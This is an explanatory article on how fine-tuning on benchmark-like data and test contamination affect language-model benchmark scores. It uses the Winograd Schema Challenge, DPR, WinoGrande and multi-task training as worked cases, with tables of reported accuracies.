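# Fine-tuning language models on benchmark-like data, and comparing scores taken on different subsets

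## What a benchmark score measures and how models are prepared for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Developers often raise a model's score by training it on data that resemble the benchmark. Some of these gains reflect a skill that carries over to other work, while others reflect little more than practice with the format. Scores are also hard to compare when two models have answered different parts of the same benchmark, because one part may be easier than the other.

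Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item, and on most benchmarks an answer is either right or wrong. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly, so a model that gets 200 of 250 items right scores 80%. Benchmarks have traditionally had two parts, a training set and a test set. Developers can see the answers to the training set and may use it however they like, while the finished models are ranked on the test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. A model that has memorized the whole training set will score perfectly on it but may still fail on anything new, so the test has to use items the model has not seen.

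The parts of a benchmark can differ greatly in size. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English-language tasks. The largest has 393,000 training examples and 20,000 test items, while the smallest has 634 and 146. The correct test answers for several tasks have never been public, so a developer has to upload the model's answers to a website to learn the score.

### The Winograd schema

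GLUE's smallest task is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern illustrate the format in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The item asks whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Most people answer "the trophy" without noticing that there was a choice. Changing "big" to "small" leaves the sentence sounding natural but makes the pronoun refer to the suitcase. The two sentences together make up one Winograd schema.

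The swap keeps crude rules from beating random guessing. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair. Since the correct answers differ, it is right on one and wrong on the other. The examiner draws one sentence from each pair at random, so the program scores 50% on average.

The changed word can still give the answer away by itself. Levesque and colleagues therefore ruled out pairs like the one about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", where the adjective alone shows what "they" refers to. Some weaker clues of this sort remained. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, cite a finding by Trichelair and colleagues that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard WSC273 collection.

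The chance score depends on the format. In WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of the candidates replaces the pronoun, and the model judges whether the new sentence follows from the original. It does not follow in 65% of the test items, so a program that always gives that answer scores 65%. The same score would be well above chance on WSC273, where guessing between the two choices gets about 50%.

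The number of items also limits what a score can show. Kocijan and colleagues argue that 100 items are more than enough to tell a program scoring 50% from people scoring about 95%, which was the purpose of the challenge. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because they can arise by chance. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that if ten programs guess at random on the Winograd collection, the best of them has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

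Levesque hoped a high score would show that a program was using commonsense knowledge to resolve such pronouns. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted this, and in a February 2011 email to Ernest Davis he predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques but no understanding. After fine-tuned models passed 90% accuracy in 2019, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, conceded that Hofstadter had been right. Accuracy measures performance on a particular set of items, so inferring a general ability from it requires a separate argument.

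### Three kinds of training data

The Winograd challenge deliberately came without a training set because its creators saw no point in training a program to solve Winograd schemas in particular. Later developers did train programs for this purpose, and language models made it easy to do.

A developer starts from a pretrained model, or base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. The meaning of a higher score after fine-tuning depends on how the training data relate to the test set.

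Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies such as paraphrases and translations, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists among its causes benchmark files that web crawlers pick up, and blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems. Levesque and colleagues had called their Winograd schemas "Google-proof" on the condition that nobody had posted the answers on the web. Davis then put the collection online, and Brown and colleagues later found 132 Winograd schemas in the training data of their model GPT-3.

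When test items appear in a model's training data, its score may reflect memorized answers, though the effect can be modest. GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the Winograd items for which a search found no overlap with its training data. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained French-English models on test items as an experiment, and their scores rose less than one might have expected.

A benchmark's own training set is a different case. The benchmark's designer supplied it for training, and it shares the test set's task and usually its source, but not its items. A gain from training on it shows that the model has learned the benchmark's version of the task, including any accidental patterns in its data. Brown and colleagues warn that a model may exploit such patterns when its training data is narrow, so even a human-level score can exaggerate its command of the underlying task. Memorising training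 examples can also lower a score. In WNLI, some training sentences recur with the opposite answer in the development set, which developers use to check progress before the real test, so a model that has memorised them gets those items wrong.

Benchmark-like data come from other sources and share only the benchmark's task or format. They can serve as an auxiliary dataset when a benchmark's training set is missing or too small. Benchmark designers sometimes recommend this. Wang and colleagues, for example, suggest using 550,000 examples from SNLI, an older collection, as extra training data for GLUE's largest task. MMLU, a widely cited test of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, comes with an auxiliary set of about 100,000 examples, all from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that improves on MMLU after training on this set may have learned facts or become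 better at choosing among four options.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this sort of preparation from contamination. They define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation task during training, whether or not it involves test items. Developers do this when they add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text. They also do it, less visibly, when they try several mixtures of pretraining text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark results.

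Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on test data as malpractice, but training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Predicting the next word is quite different from answering questions, so developers have good reason to train models for the second task. The researchers' complaint is that when one developer has done more of this training than another, the difference between their models' scores may reflect a difference in preparation. Among the 56 models they studied, differences in preparation largely accounted for the lead of newer models over older ones.

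The word "contamination" sometimes has a much broader meaning. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes a "domain-level" kind, in which the training examples come from the same distribution as the test items, as two random halves of one benchmark do. By that definition, an official training set of this kind contaminates its own test set. *IronLLM* (2026), a developers' report on a family of compact models, uses a narrower definition. It counts a fine-tuning example as contamination only when it matches a benchmark item both in meaning and in what it tests, and it excludes related examples of independent origin. The narrow definition is more useful because it separates a model that may have stored the answer from one that has practised the task. But a statement that a model is free of contamination can mean either thing, so the reader has to check which definition it uses.

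### How preparation has changed

For most of the 2010s, people comparing benchmark scores had little need to ask about training data. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), benchmark designers generally specified the training set as well as the test set, so competing models learned the task from the same labelled examples. This was the period of ImageNet, the decade's leading image-recognition benchmark. A model's accuracy on one dataset did not predict its accuracy on another, but models ranked similarly across datasets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that popular models ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. GLUE kept the common training sets but accepted any method that could produce answers for all nine tasks, including pretraining on outside text, so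 models were already beginning to differ in what they had learned before training on the tasks.

In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, leaving its weights unchanged. In the few-shot setting, the prompt (the text that the model receives) contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by the new question. In the zero-shot setting, it contains only an instruction. Brown and colleagues argued that collecting a large labelled dataset for every new task is laborious, and that people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples.

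Even this light preparation can change a score substantially. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples in the prompt, 25.3% with one, and 41.5% in the few-shot setting, with the same model and stored knowledge each time. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3. If so, much of what the examples supplied was the format.

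As prompting spread, some developers continued fine-tuning, and published scores were no longer comparable. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that on HellaSwag, a popular commonsense test, some reported scores came from fine-tuned models and others from prompted ones. The original papers for two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no test datasets in common. Liang and colleagues therefore ran 30 models on a shared set of tests with the same five-example prompts. This equalised the final step of preparation but not the earlier training, and they acknowledge that the models may have had very different exposure to the test material.

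The earlier training is now the larger unknown because developers choose their own data and often keep it private. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) calls the prevailing method "direct evaluation", in which the evaluator tests each model as it comes, regardless of how it was trained. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares the result to an exam in which the weaker student may score higher because they crammed better.

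Outsiders can seldom check how much a model's training data overlaps with test data. Zhang et al., in *Position*, a later version of *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 models and found that developers reported this overlap for only nine. Four of the nine had openly licensed training data that anyone could search, and the other five had published methods and statistics. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies and judged that none adequately disclosed the overlap. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index had also revised its criteria and added companies, so the fall does not purely reflect a change in behaviour.

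The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this applies to models that reach the market from 2 August 2025 onwards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains that the official template balances the public's interest against the provider's need for confidentiality. A summary may help readers see what sort of data a model was trained on, but they can't use it to search for a particular test item.

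Interpreting a benchmark score therefore requires knowing what data the developer trained the model on and which items the evaluator scored. The items are easy to forget because a benchmark's name suggests one fixed test. A "Winograd" score may refer to WSC273, to a version with 285 sentences, or to the differently framed task in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 scored 88.6% on WSC273 and 80.1% on the SuperGLUE task.

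When a model scores lower after possibly leaked items are removed from a benchmark, it can be hard to tell whether it had memorised those items or they were just easier. Brown and colleagues flagged 29% of the items in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, as possibly present in GPT-3's training data. On the remaining items, the model's accuracy was three percentage points lower. Memorisation could explain the drop, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar one. They suspected that the flagged items were easier than the rest but could not prove it, and they published the PIQA score with an asterisk.

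## Fine-tuning on an auxiliary dataset: the Winograd case

Developers nearly solved the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019 by fine-tuning pretrained models on sentences that resembled the test. Three years earlier, the challenge had run as a competition, and the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. A model that Vid Kocijan worked on as a graduate student at the University of Oxford reached 72.5% on WSC273 in May 2019, and one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 90.1% that November. In their 2022 history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues recall the language researcher Ed Hovy saying in 2011 that a smart graduate student could very likely work out a solution, given the right resources.

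### Filling in the pronoun

In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) worked mainly with BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. BERT learns to predict hidden, or masked, words in a text from the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next word.

A Winograd item fits this kind of prediction well. The program hides the pronoun, so the trophy sentence becomes "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because ___ is too big." BERT gives the probability of each candidate in the blank, and the program picks the more probable one. If a candidate has several tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads), the program leaves one blank per token and averages the log probabilities, so that long candidates don't score lower merely because they have more tokens.

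BERT can answer items this way without any fine-tuning. To fine-tune it, Kocijan and colleagues needed a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is and that training tries to reduce. For a sentence s with the correct candidate c₁ and the wrong candidate c₂, they used:

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β)

Here P(c₁|s) is the probability that BERT gives to the correct candidate in the blank. The first term shrinks as that probability rises. The second term, the margin term, is zero when the correct candidate's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by at least β. Otherwise it grows with the shortfall, weighted by α.

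One stage of training used α = 20 and β = 0.2, so the margin term is zero only if the correct candidate is at least about 22% more probable than the wrong one. Suppose the trophy is the correct answer, and BERT gives it a probability of 0.3 and the suitcase 0.2. The margin term is then zero, and the loss is about 1.2. If the two probabilities are swapped, the loss is about 13.7, of which the margin term contributes 12.1. Sentences that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong therefore have the most influence on training. The margin term also acts directly on the comparison between the candidates, which is all that determines the score.

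### DPR and the six repeated sentences

WSC273 is too small to split into training and test sets, so Kocijan and colleagues looked for similar sentences elsewhere. The Definite Pronoun Resolution dataset (DPR, which they call WSCR) dates from 2012. Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng had 30 undergraduates write 1,886 sentences in the Winograd style, and divided them into 1,322 training examples and 564 test examples. The rules were looser than Levesque's. One pair says that lions ate zebras "because they are predators" or "because they are meaty". A program can answer the first version just by associating predators with lions.

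Six of the DPR training examples closely resemble examples in WSC273. Kocijan and colleagues removed them before training, which left 1,316. Leaving them in would have contaminated the test, because the model would have trained on the answers to six test items in each of up to 30 passes through the data.

The six overlapping items make up 2.2% of WSC273, which is more than some of the differences researchers report on this test. Juri Opitz and Anette Frank had also trained an earlier system on DPR and tested it on WSC273. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Opitz and Frank did not report removing the overlap.

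Taking extra Winograd sentences from WNLI carries a similar risk, because its training and development sets overlap heavily with WSC273. Kocijan and colleagues used only the WNLI test set, whose sentences come from a separate collection. They chose their training settings by accuracy on the DPR test set, without using WSC273.

### MaskedWiki and the results

DPR is small, and Kocijan and colleagues wanted more data than people could write by hand, so they generated MaskedWiki from English Wikipedia. A program found sentences in which the same noun occurs twice, hid the second occurrence, and offered the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. This produced about 130 million examples, of which they kept a random 2.4 million.

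The examples look like Winograd items but seldom meet the rules for them. Kocijan and colleagues sorted a sample of 200 by hand and judged 45% hard and 45.5% easy. The easy ones were often easy because the wrong noun made the sentence ungrammatical. Another 8.5% had no clear answer, and 1% resulted from parsing errors.

Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 61.9% on WSC273. Fine-tuning on DPR alone raised the score to 71.4%. Fine-tuning on MaskedWiki alone left the score at 61.9%, although MaskedWiki has more than a thousand times as many examples as DPR. Training on MaskedWiki first and DPR afterwards gave the best result, 72.5%.

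Fine-tuning on DPR raised BERT's score from 169 correct answers out of 273 to 195, and adding MaskedWiki raised it by only three more. Kocijan and colleagues left the statistical significance of MaskedWiki's contribution to future work, and a difference of three answers is too small to establish it.

MaskedWiki looks more useful on WNLI, where the scores were 65.8% without fine-tuning, 71.2% with MaskedWiki, 71.9% with DPR and 74.7% with both. The test is so small that the difference between 71.9% and 74.7% is only four items. No earlier system had beaten the 65% baseline of always giving the more common answer. To get these scores, Kocijan and colleagues first converted each WNLI item back into a sentence with a blank. They located the pronoun by matching the two sentences, and used the other nouns as rival candidates.

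Fine-tuning on DPR improved BERT's accuracy both on sentences where word associations hint at the answer and on those where they don't. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% on the 37 sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative, and from 60.2% to 69.9% on the rest. A stricter test uses sentences in which the two parties can trade places, as when Jim yells at Kevin instead of Kevin at Jim. The correct answer changes with the swap, and the model's answer should change too. BERT did this correctly 45.8% of the time before fine-tuning on DPR and only 55.0% afterwards.

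### WinoGrande and the AfLite filter

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset meant to be much larger than DPR and harder to solve with accidental clues. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the sentences in pairs for 40 cents a pair. People asked to invent such pairs from nothing tend to repeat themselves, so each worker had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. The two sentences in a pair had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences.

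Three other workers then checked each sentence. It passed if most of them chose the right answer, they found the sentence unambiguous, and the words near the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 sentences passed.

Checking sentences one at a time cannot reveal patterns that run through a whole dataset. In one WinoGrande pair, a monkey plays with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other, so "them" means the balls in the first and the blocks in the second. The pair seems fine in isolation, but if many pairs match a positive word to the thing someone likes, a model can learn to rely on that match without following the story.

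Sakaguchi and colleagues designed the AfLite algorithm to find such items automatically. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on about 6,000 of the sentences, which they then discarded. They used this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence. They then trained 64 simple classifiers, each on the embeddings of a random 10,000 sentences, and had each classifier predict the answers for the sentences it had not seen. If at least 75% of the predictions for a sentence were correct, its embedding probably contained an easy clue. The algorithm removed the 500 most predictable sentences and repeated the process with new classifiers until fewer than 500 sentences reached the 75% threshold.

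The filter left 12,282 sentences. Before filtering, the embeddings fell into two visible clusters according to which option was correct. Filtering reduced the KL divergence between the clusters, which is zero when two distributions are identical, from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting sentences at random or filtering them by word statistics barely changed the divergence.

Of the filtered sentences, 1,267 became the development set and 1,767 the test set. The remaining 9,248 went into the training set, along with about 31,000 that AfLite had rejected. The full dataset has 43,972 sentences, 40,938 of them for training. People answer 94% of the test items correctly.

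Not all of the 12,282 items that passed the filter are proper Winograd schemas. In their 2022 history, Kocijan and colleagues give examples that simple association still solves, such as one where "terrible nerves" points to the man with anxiety. Another example states its own answer by mentioning square tablecloths before asking whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. AfLite also often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues count 56% of the remaining sentences as having no twin, which leaves those sentences without the original protection against crude rules.

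### How the score depends on the amount of data

Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on training sets of five sizes and tested it on WinoGrande's own test items, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training examples | Accuracy on the WinoGrande test set |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

Each row has about four times as many examples as the one above it. The early steps add eight or nine percentage points, and the last one adds about four. Sakaguchi and colleagues extended the curve and estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 examples to match people. Within two years UNICORN, a larger model fine-tuned on WinoGrande and several related datasets, scored about 91%.

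The choice of examples matters as well as the number. RoBERTa stayed at chance when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 filtered examples, but it scored 74.7% when they trained it on 10,234 examples from the full training set. The sentences that AfLite had rejected as too easy for a test were evidently important for training. They may help the model start learning, or they may teach patterns that are still present, though weaker, in the test items. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

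Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 90.1% on WSC273 without training on any part of that test. When they fine-tuned it on DPR instead, it scored 83.1%. WinoGrande, the larger dataset, had a smaller advantage on other tests. On PDP, a related set of 80 pronoun problems, RoBERTa scored 87.5% with WinoGrande and 86.3% with DPR, a difference of one problem.

### Better data or a better model

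The best score on WSC273 rose by almost 18 percentage points between May and November 2019, but both the fine-tuning data and the model changed. The table below lists scores for models that were not fine-tuned or were fine-tuned on only one or two Winograd-like datasets. Kocijan and colleagues tested BERT and the first GPT. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested RoBERTa and also list the GPT-2 score. The GPT-3 score comes from Brown and colleagues.

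| Model | Fine-tuned on | WSC273 | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | nothing | 55.3% | – |
| GPT | DPR | 67.4% | – |
| BERT (small version) | nothing | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| BERT (small version) | DPR | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| BERT (large version) | nothing | 61.9% | 65.8% |
| BERT (large version) | MaskedWiki | 61.9% | 71.2% |
| BERT (large version) | DPR | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| BERT (large version) | MaskedWiki, then DPR | 72.5% | 74.7% |
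| RoBERTa | DPR | 83.1% | – |
| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% | – |
| GPT-2 | nothing | 70.7% | – |
| GPT-3 | nothing | 88.3% | – |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had longer pretraining on more text. When both are fine-tuned on DPR, RoBERTa scores 11.7 points higher than BERT. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande instead of DPR adds another 7.0 points. So the better pretraining contributed at least as much as the better dataset.

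This split is only approximate, because Kocijan and colleagues trained on 1,316 DPR sentences and had the model fill in blanks, while Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on both parts of DPR and had the model compare two completed sentences. WinoGrande gives a cleaner comparison, because Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned both BERT and RoBERTa on the same data. BERT scored 64.9% and RoBERTa 79.1%, so better pretraining alone added about 14 points.

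The small version of BERT scored 62.3% after fine-tuning on DPR, almost the same as the large version without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the large version's score by 9.5 points and the small version's by 5.9. We would expect this difference if fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, because the larger model would have learned more.

Winograd scores rose from 55.3% to 88.3% across the three GPT models without any fine-tuning. In 2019, approaching 90% required fine-tuning on thousands of Winograd-like sentences, but a year later a much larger model could come close without them. The Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data seem to have had little effect on its score. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 70.2% without examples and 77.7% with some in the prompt, the latter slightly below RoBERTa's score after fine-tuning on 40,938 examples.

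### Why a small dataset can help so much

BERT gave 26 more correct answers after fine-tuning on DPR, although a model can't learn much about suitcases, city councils and the other subjects of WSC273 from DPR's 1,316 sentences. The most likely explanation is that BERT had acquired relevant knowledge in pretraining but did not apply it well to this task. Pretraining taught it to predict the missing word, and in the trophy sentence the most natural word is probably "it". Fine-tuning with the margin term trained BERT to compare "the trophy" carefully with "the suitcase", which pretraining had not done.

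The contrast between DPR and MaskedWiki supports this. MaskedWiki's 2.4 million examples made no difference on WSC273 by themselves, while DPR's 1,316 helped, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. DPR resembles the test more closely, particularly in having pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. To test whether the pairs help, Kocijan and colleagues took the BERT already trained on MaskedWiki and fine-tuned it on half of DPR in two ways. Using complete pairs led to 70.3% on WSC273, compared with 66.3% when the half contained only one sentence from each pair. The amount of data was the same, so the pairs themselves seem to help, presumably by showing the model that the answer depends on the word that changes.

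If a model can have the knowledge without applying it, how the developer poses the question should also matter a lot. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*. On the public ranking for SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task, accuracy had jumped from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa appeared, but the format had changed at the same time. The official baseline, which used BERT, was given a single candidate and had to predict whether the pronoun referred to it. RoBERTa's developers hid the pronoun and had the model compare all the candidates, much as Kocijan and colleagues had done.

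Liu and colleagues kept the model and the 554 training examples fixed and varied only the format. They tried six formats, with 60 training runs for each under randomly chosen settings. The compare-the-candidates format scored higher on the validation items than the judge-one-candidate format, by 21.1 percentage points with RoBERTa and 10.5 with BERT. Much of the apparent gain on the SuperGLUE task therefore came from the change in format.

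Part of the effect needs no extra learning, because a model that has learned to judge candidates one by one can still compare its judgments at test time and choose the strongest. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, this framing alone added 2 to 6 points. It lets the model answer by elimination, which they considered beside the point of the test. Another part of the effect comes from reliability. The best format uses the ability to fill blanks that RoBERTa learned in pretraining, and its results varied little between runs, while most other formats were very sensitive to the training settings. On the test set, where Liu and colleagues combined the five best runs for each format, the 21-point gap shrank to 6, with scores of 86% and 80%, so a developer can make up for much of a poor format with enough attempts.

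*Does the Objective Matter?* (Yordanov, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict this. It compares four training objectives, which differ in how the model chooses a candidate and how its loss is computed. One fills in the blank, another ranks two completed sentences, a third compares the internal representations of the pronoun and the candidates, and the fourth compares the attention that links them. All four used RoBERTa and the full WinoGrande training set, with 20 random starting points each. The average scores on WSC273 ranged only from 89.0% to 90.2%, a difference of about three items.

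The two results are compatible because the experiments were run under different conditions. All four objectives that Yordanov and colleagues tested have the model choose between two candidates, while the weakest formats in the earlier experiment showed it only one. Their experiment also used about 74 times as many training examples. A model fine-tuned on 554 examples depends heavily on a format that suits its pretraining, whereas a model fine-tuned on 40,938 can probably learn an unfamiliar one.

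Yordanov and colleagues also found that training often failed. In their search for good settings, 28% to 49% of runs, depending on the objective, never got clearly above chance. Even with its best settings, the sentence-ranking objective failed on 3 of 30 starting points. A developer who tries an auxiliary dataset once and sees no gain may only have had an unlucky run.

The 9.5-point gain from fine-tuning on DPR in 2019 came from the training rather than a change of format, because Kocijan and colleagues used the same fill-in-the-blank format before and after. A developer who changes the format and the data together has to test the model without fine-tuning in the new format before crediting the data.

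Results on WinoGrande show that learning the task and its format does not fully explain the gains from fine-tuning. RoBERTa was at chance with 160 training examples and was still improving at 40,938, whereas its score should have risen quickly and then levelled off if it were learning only the task and format. After fine-tuning on DPR, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on WSC273 but only 58.9% on WinoGrande. It had already learned the task, so the harder test required something that DPR had not taught it.

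It is harder to tell what the models gained from the larger dataset. It could be knowledge about everyday situations, a better way of applying such knowledge, or more of the accidental patterns that Winograd-like datasets share. RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 84.4% on COPA, a test about causes and effects, without training on COPA. This result suggests that the gain was not limited to pronouns, but COPA also offers two options and may share some of the same accidental patterns. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that their own record scores might partly reflect flaws in the older tests, and they left the question open.

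### Scores since then

Fine-tuning a model for Winograd schemas is now largely of historical interest, since leading models solve nearly all of them without it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed 5 faulty items from a sample of 200 and tested the leading models of January 2025 on the other 195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors and OpenAI's o1 made 5, or about 98% and 97% correct. Most models missed an item in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. They answered that "it" was the pen, but the correct answer is the coffee.

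The prompt and the scoring method still matter for models without task training. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports scores of about 51% to 66% for the GPT-3.5 series on Winograd items with no examples in the prompt. GPT-3 had scored 88.3% when Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two readings instead of asking for an answer. The models and items also differ, so the gap only suggests that format has an effect.

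Models that do better on the schemas may still be less accurate on some ordinary pronouns. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares prompted language models of up to 70 billion parameters with systems trained specifically to work out which words refer to the same thing. The specialised systems did relatively poorly on Winograd schemas but were more accurate than the language models on certain pronouns from natural text.

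On WinoGrande the effect of task training is still visible. Its test answers are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 1,267 development items, where RoBERTa scored 79.3% in 2019. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 with examples in the prompt and 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. In October 2026, *Think Twice* reported scores between 61% and 71% for small open base models given identical prompts. RoBERTa is far smaller than most of these models, but it had been trained on 40,938 similar sentences.

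*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two newer models on the same development items, tested without any examples. Qwen3.8-27B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, scored about 76%, a little below the 2019 RoBERTa model. Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed options, scored 91.4%. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that score comes from training on similar sentences.

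## Training on several related tasks

Between 2019 and 2021, the record accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 79.1% to 91.3%. UnifiedQA and UNICORN, the models that set new records, were trained on several other question-answering tasks before WinoGrande. Both were far larger than RoBERTa, the 2019 leader, and most of the rise came from their size. The extra tasks helped mainly when WinoGrande examples were scarce.

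### Three procedures and their costs

In intermediate-task training, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on a related task with plenty of data and then fine-tunes it again on the target task. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tested this on the GLUE tasks. Their clearest success involved MNLI, GLUE's largest task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is nearly the same task but has only 2,500 training examples. Training BERT on MNLI before RTE raised its accuracy on the RTE development items from 70.0% to 83.4%.

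Training on an intermediate task adds one round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. Fewer runs fail, which offsets some of the added compute. With 5,000 examples of SST, a film-review sentiment task, five of 20 BERT runs failed without the intermediate step and one failed with it. Finding a good intermediate task can take more compute, since Phang and colleagues recommend trying several and keeping whichever does best on the development set.

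Multi-task training trains one model on all the tasks in a single run. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes MT-DNN, a model built this way at Microsoft. BERT formed the shared body of the model, and each GLUE task had its own small output layer. The training program split every dataset into small batches, shuffled the batches from all the tasks together, and updated the shared layers after each batch. The drawback is that adding a task later means more training on the whole mixture.

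The remaining procedure is multi-task training followed by separate fine-tuning on each target task. It requires an extra training run per task and produces a separate model for each. MT-DNN's published GLUE score of 82.7 comes from this procedure. Multi-task training alone scored 81.7, and BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 80.5.

MT-DNN also changed how the model answered QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model ranked the candidate sentences instead of judging each one separately. As with the Winograd formats, much of the gain came from this change in how the model answered. On the original version of QNLI, ranking raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.1% without training on other tasks, and multi-task training added another 1.3 points.

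Phang and colleagues compared all three procedures on RTE, with the first GPT as the model and MNLI as the related task. Fine-tuning on RTE alone gave 54.2%. Training on MNLI and then RTE gave 70.4%, training on both together gave 68.6%, and training on both together and then on RTE alone gave 67.5%. RTE has fewer than 300 development items, so the best of the three procedures gave about eight more correct answers than the worst. The worst gave about 37 more than fine-tuning on RTE alone.

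### How much of each task to include

Multi-task training requires a decision about how often to draw from each dataset. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared several rules while developing T5, which treats every task as reading one text and writing another. If dataset m has eₘ examples, their basic rule draws from it with probability

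rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K)

where K is a cap on the size that counts and the sum runs over all the datasets. Without the cap, the rule simply follows dataset size. Temperature scaling raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a higher T brings the shares closer together. Equal mixing ignores size altogether.

Suppose three datasets have 400,000, 40,000 and 1,000 examples, and training draws 100,000 examples in total.

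| Rule | Large dataset | Medium dataset | Small dataset | Average appearances of each small-dataset example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Proportional, K = 50,000 | 54.9% | 44.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Temperature, T = 2, no cap | 73.2% | 23.1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33 |

The model never trains on most of the small dataset under the proportional rule. With equal mixing, it trains on each example in the small dataset 33 times and may memorise the answers, while covering only a twelfth of the large dataset.

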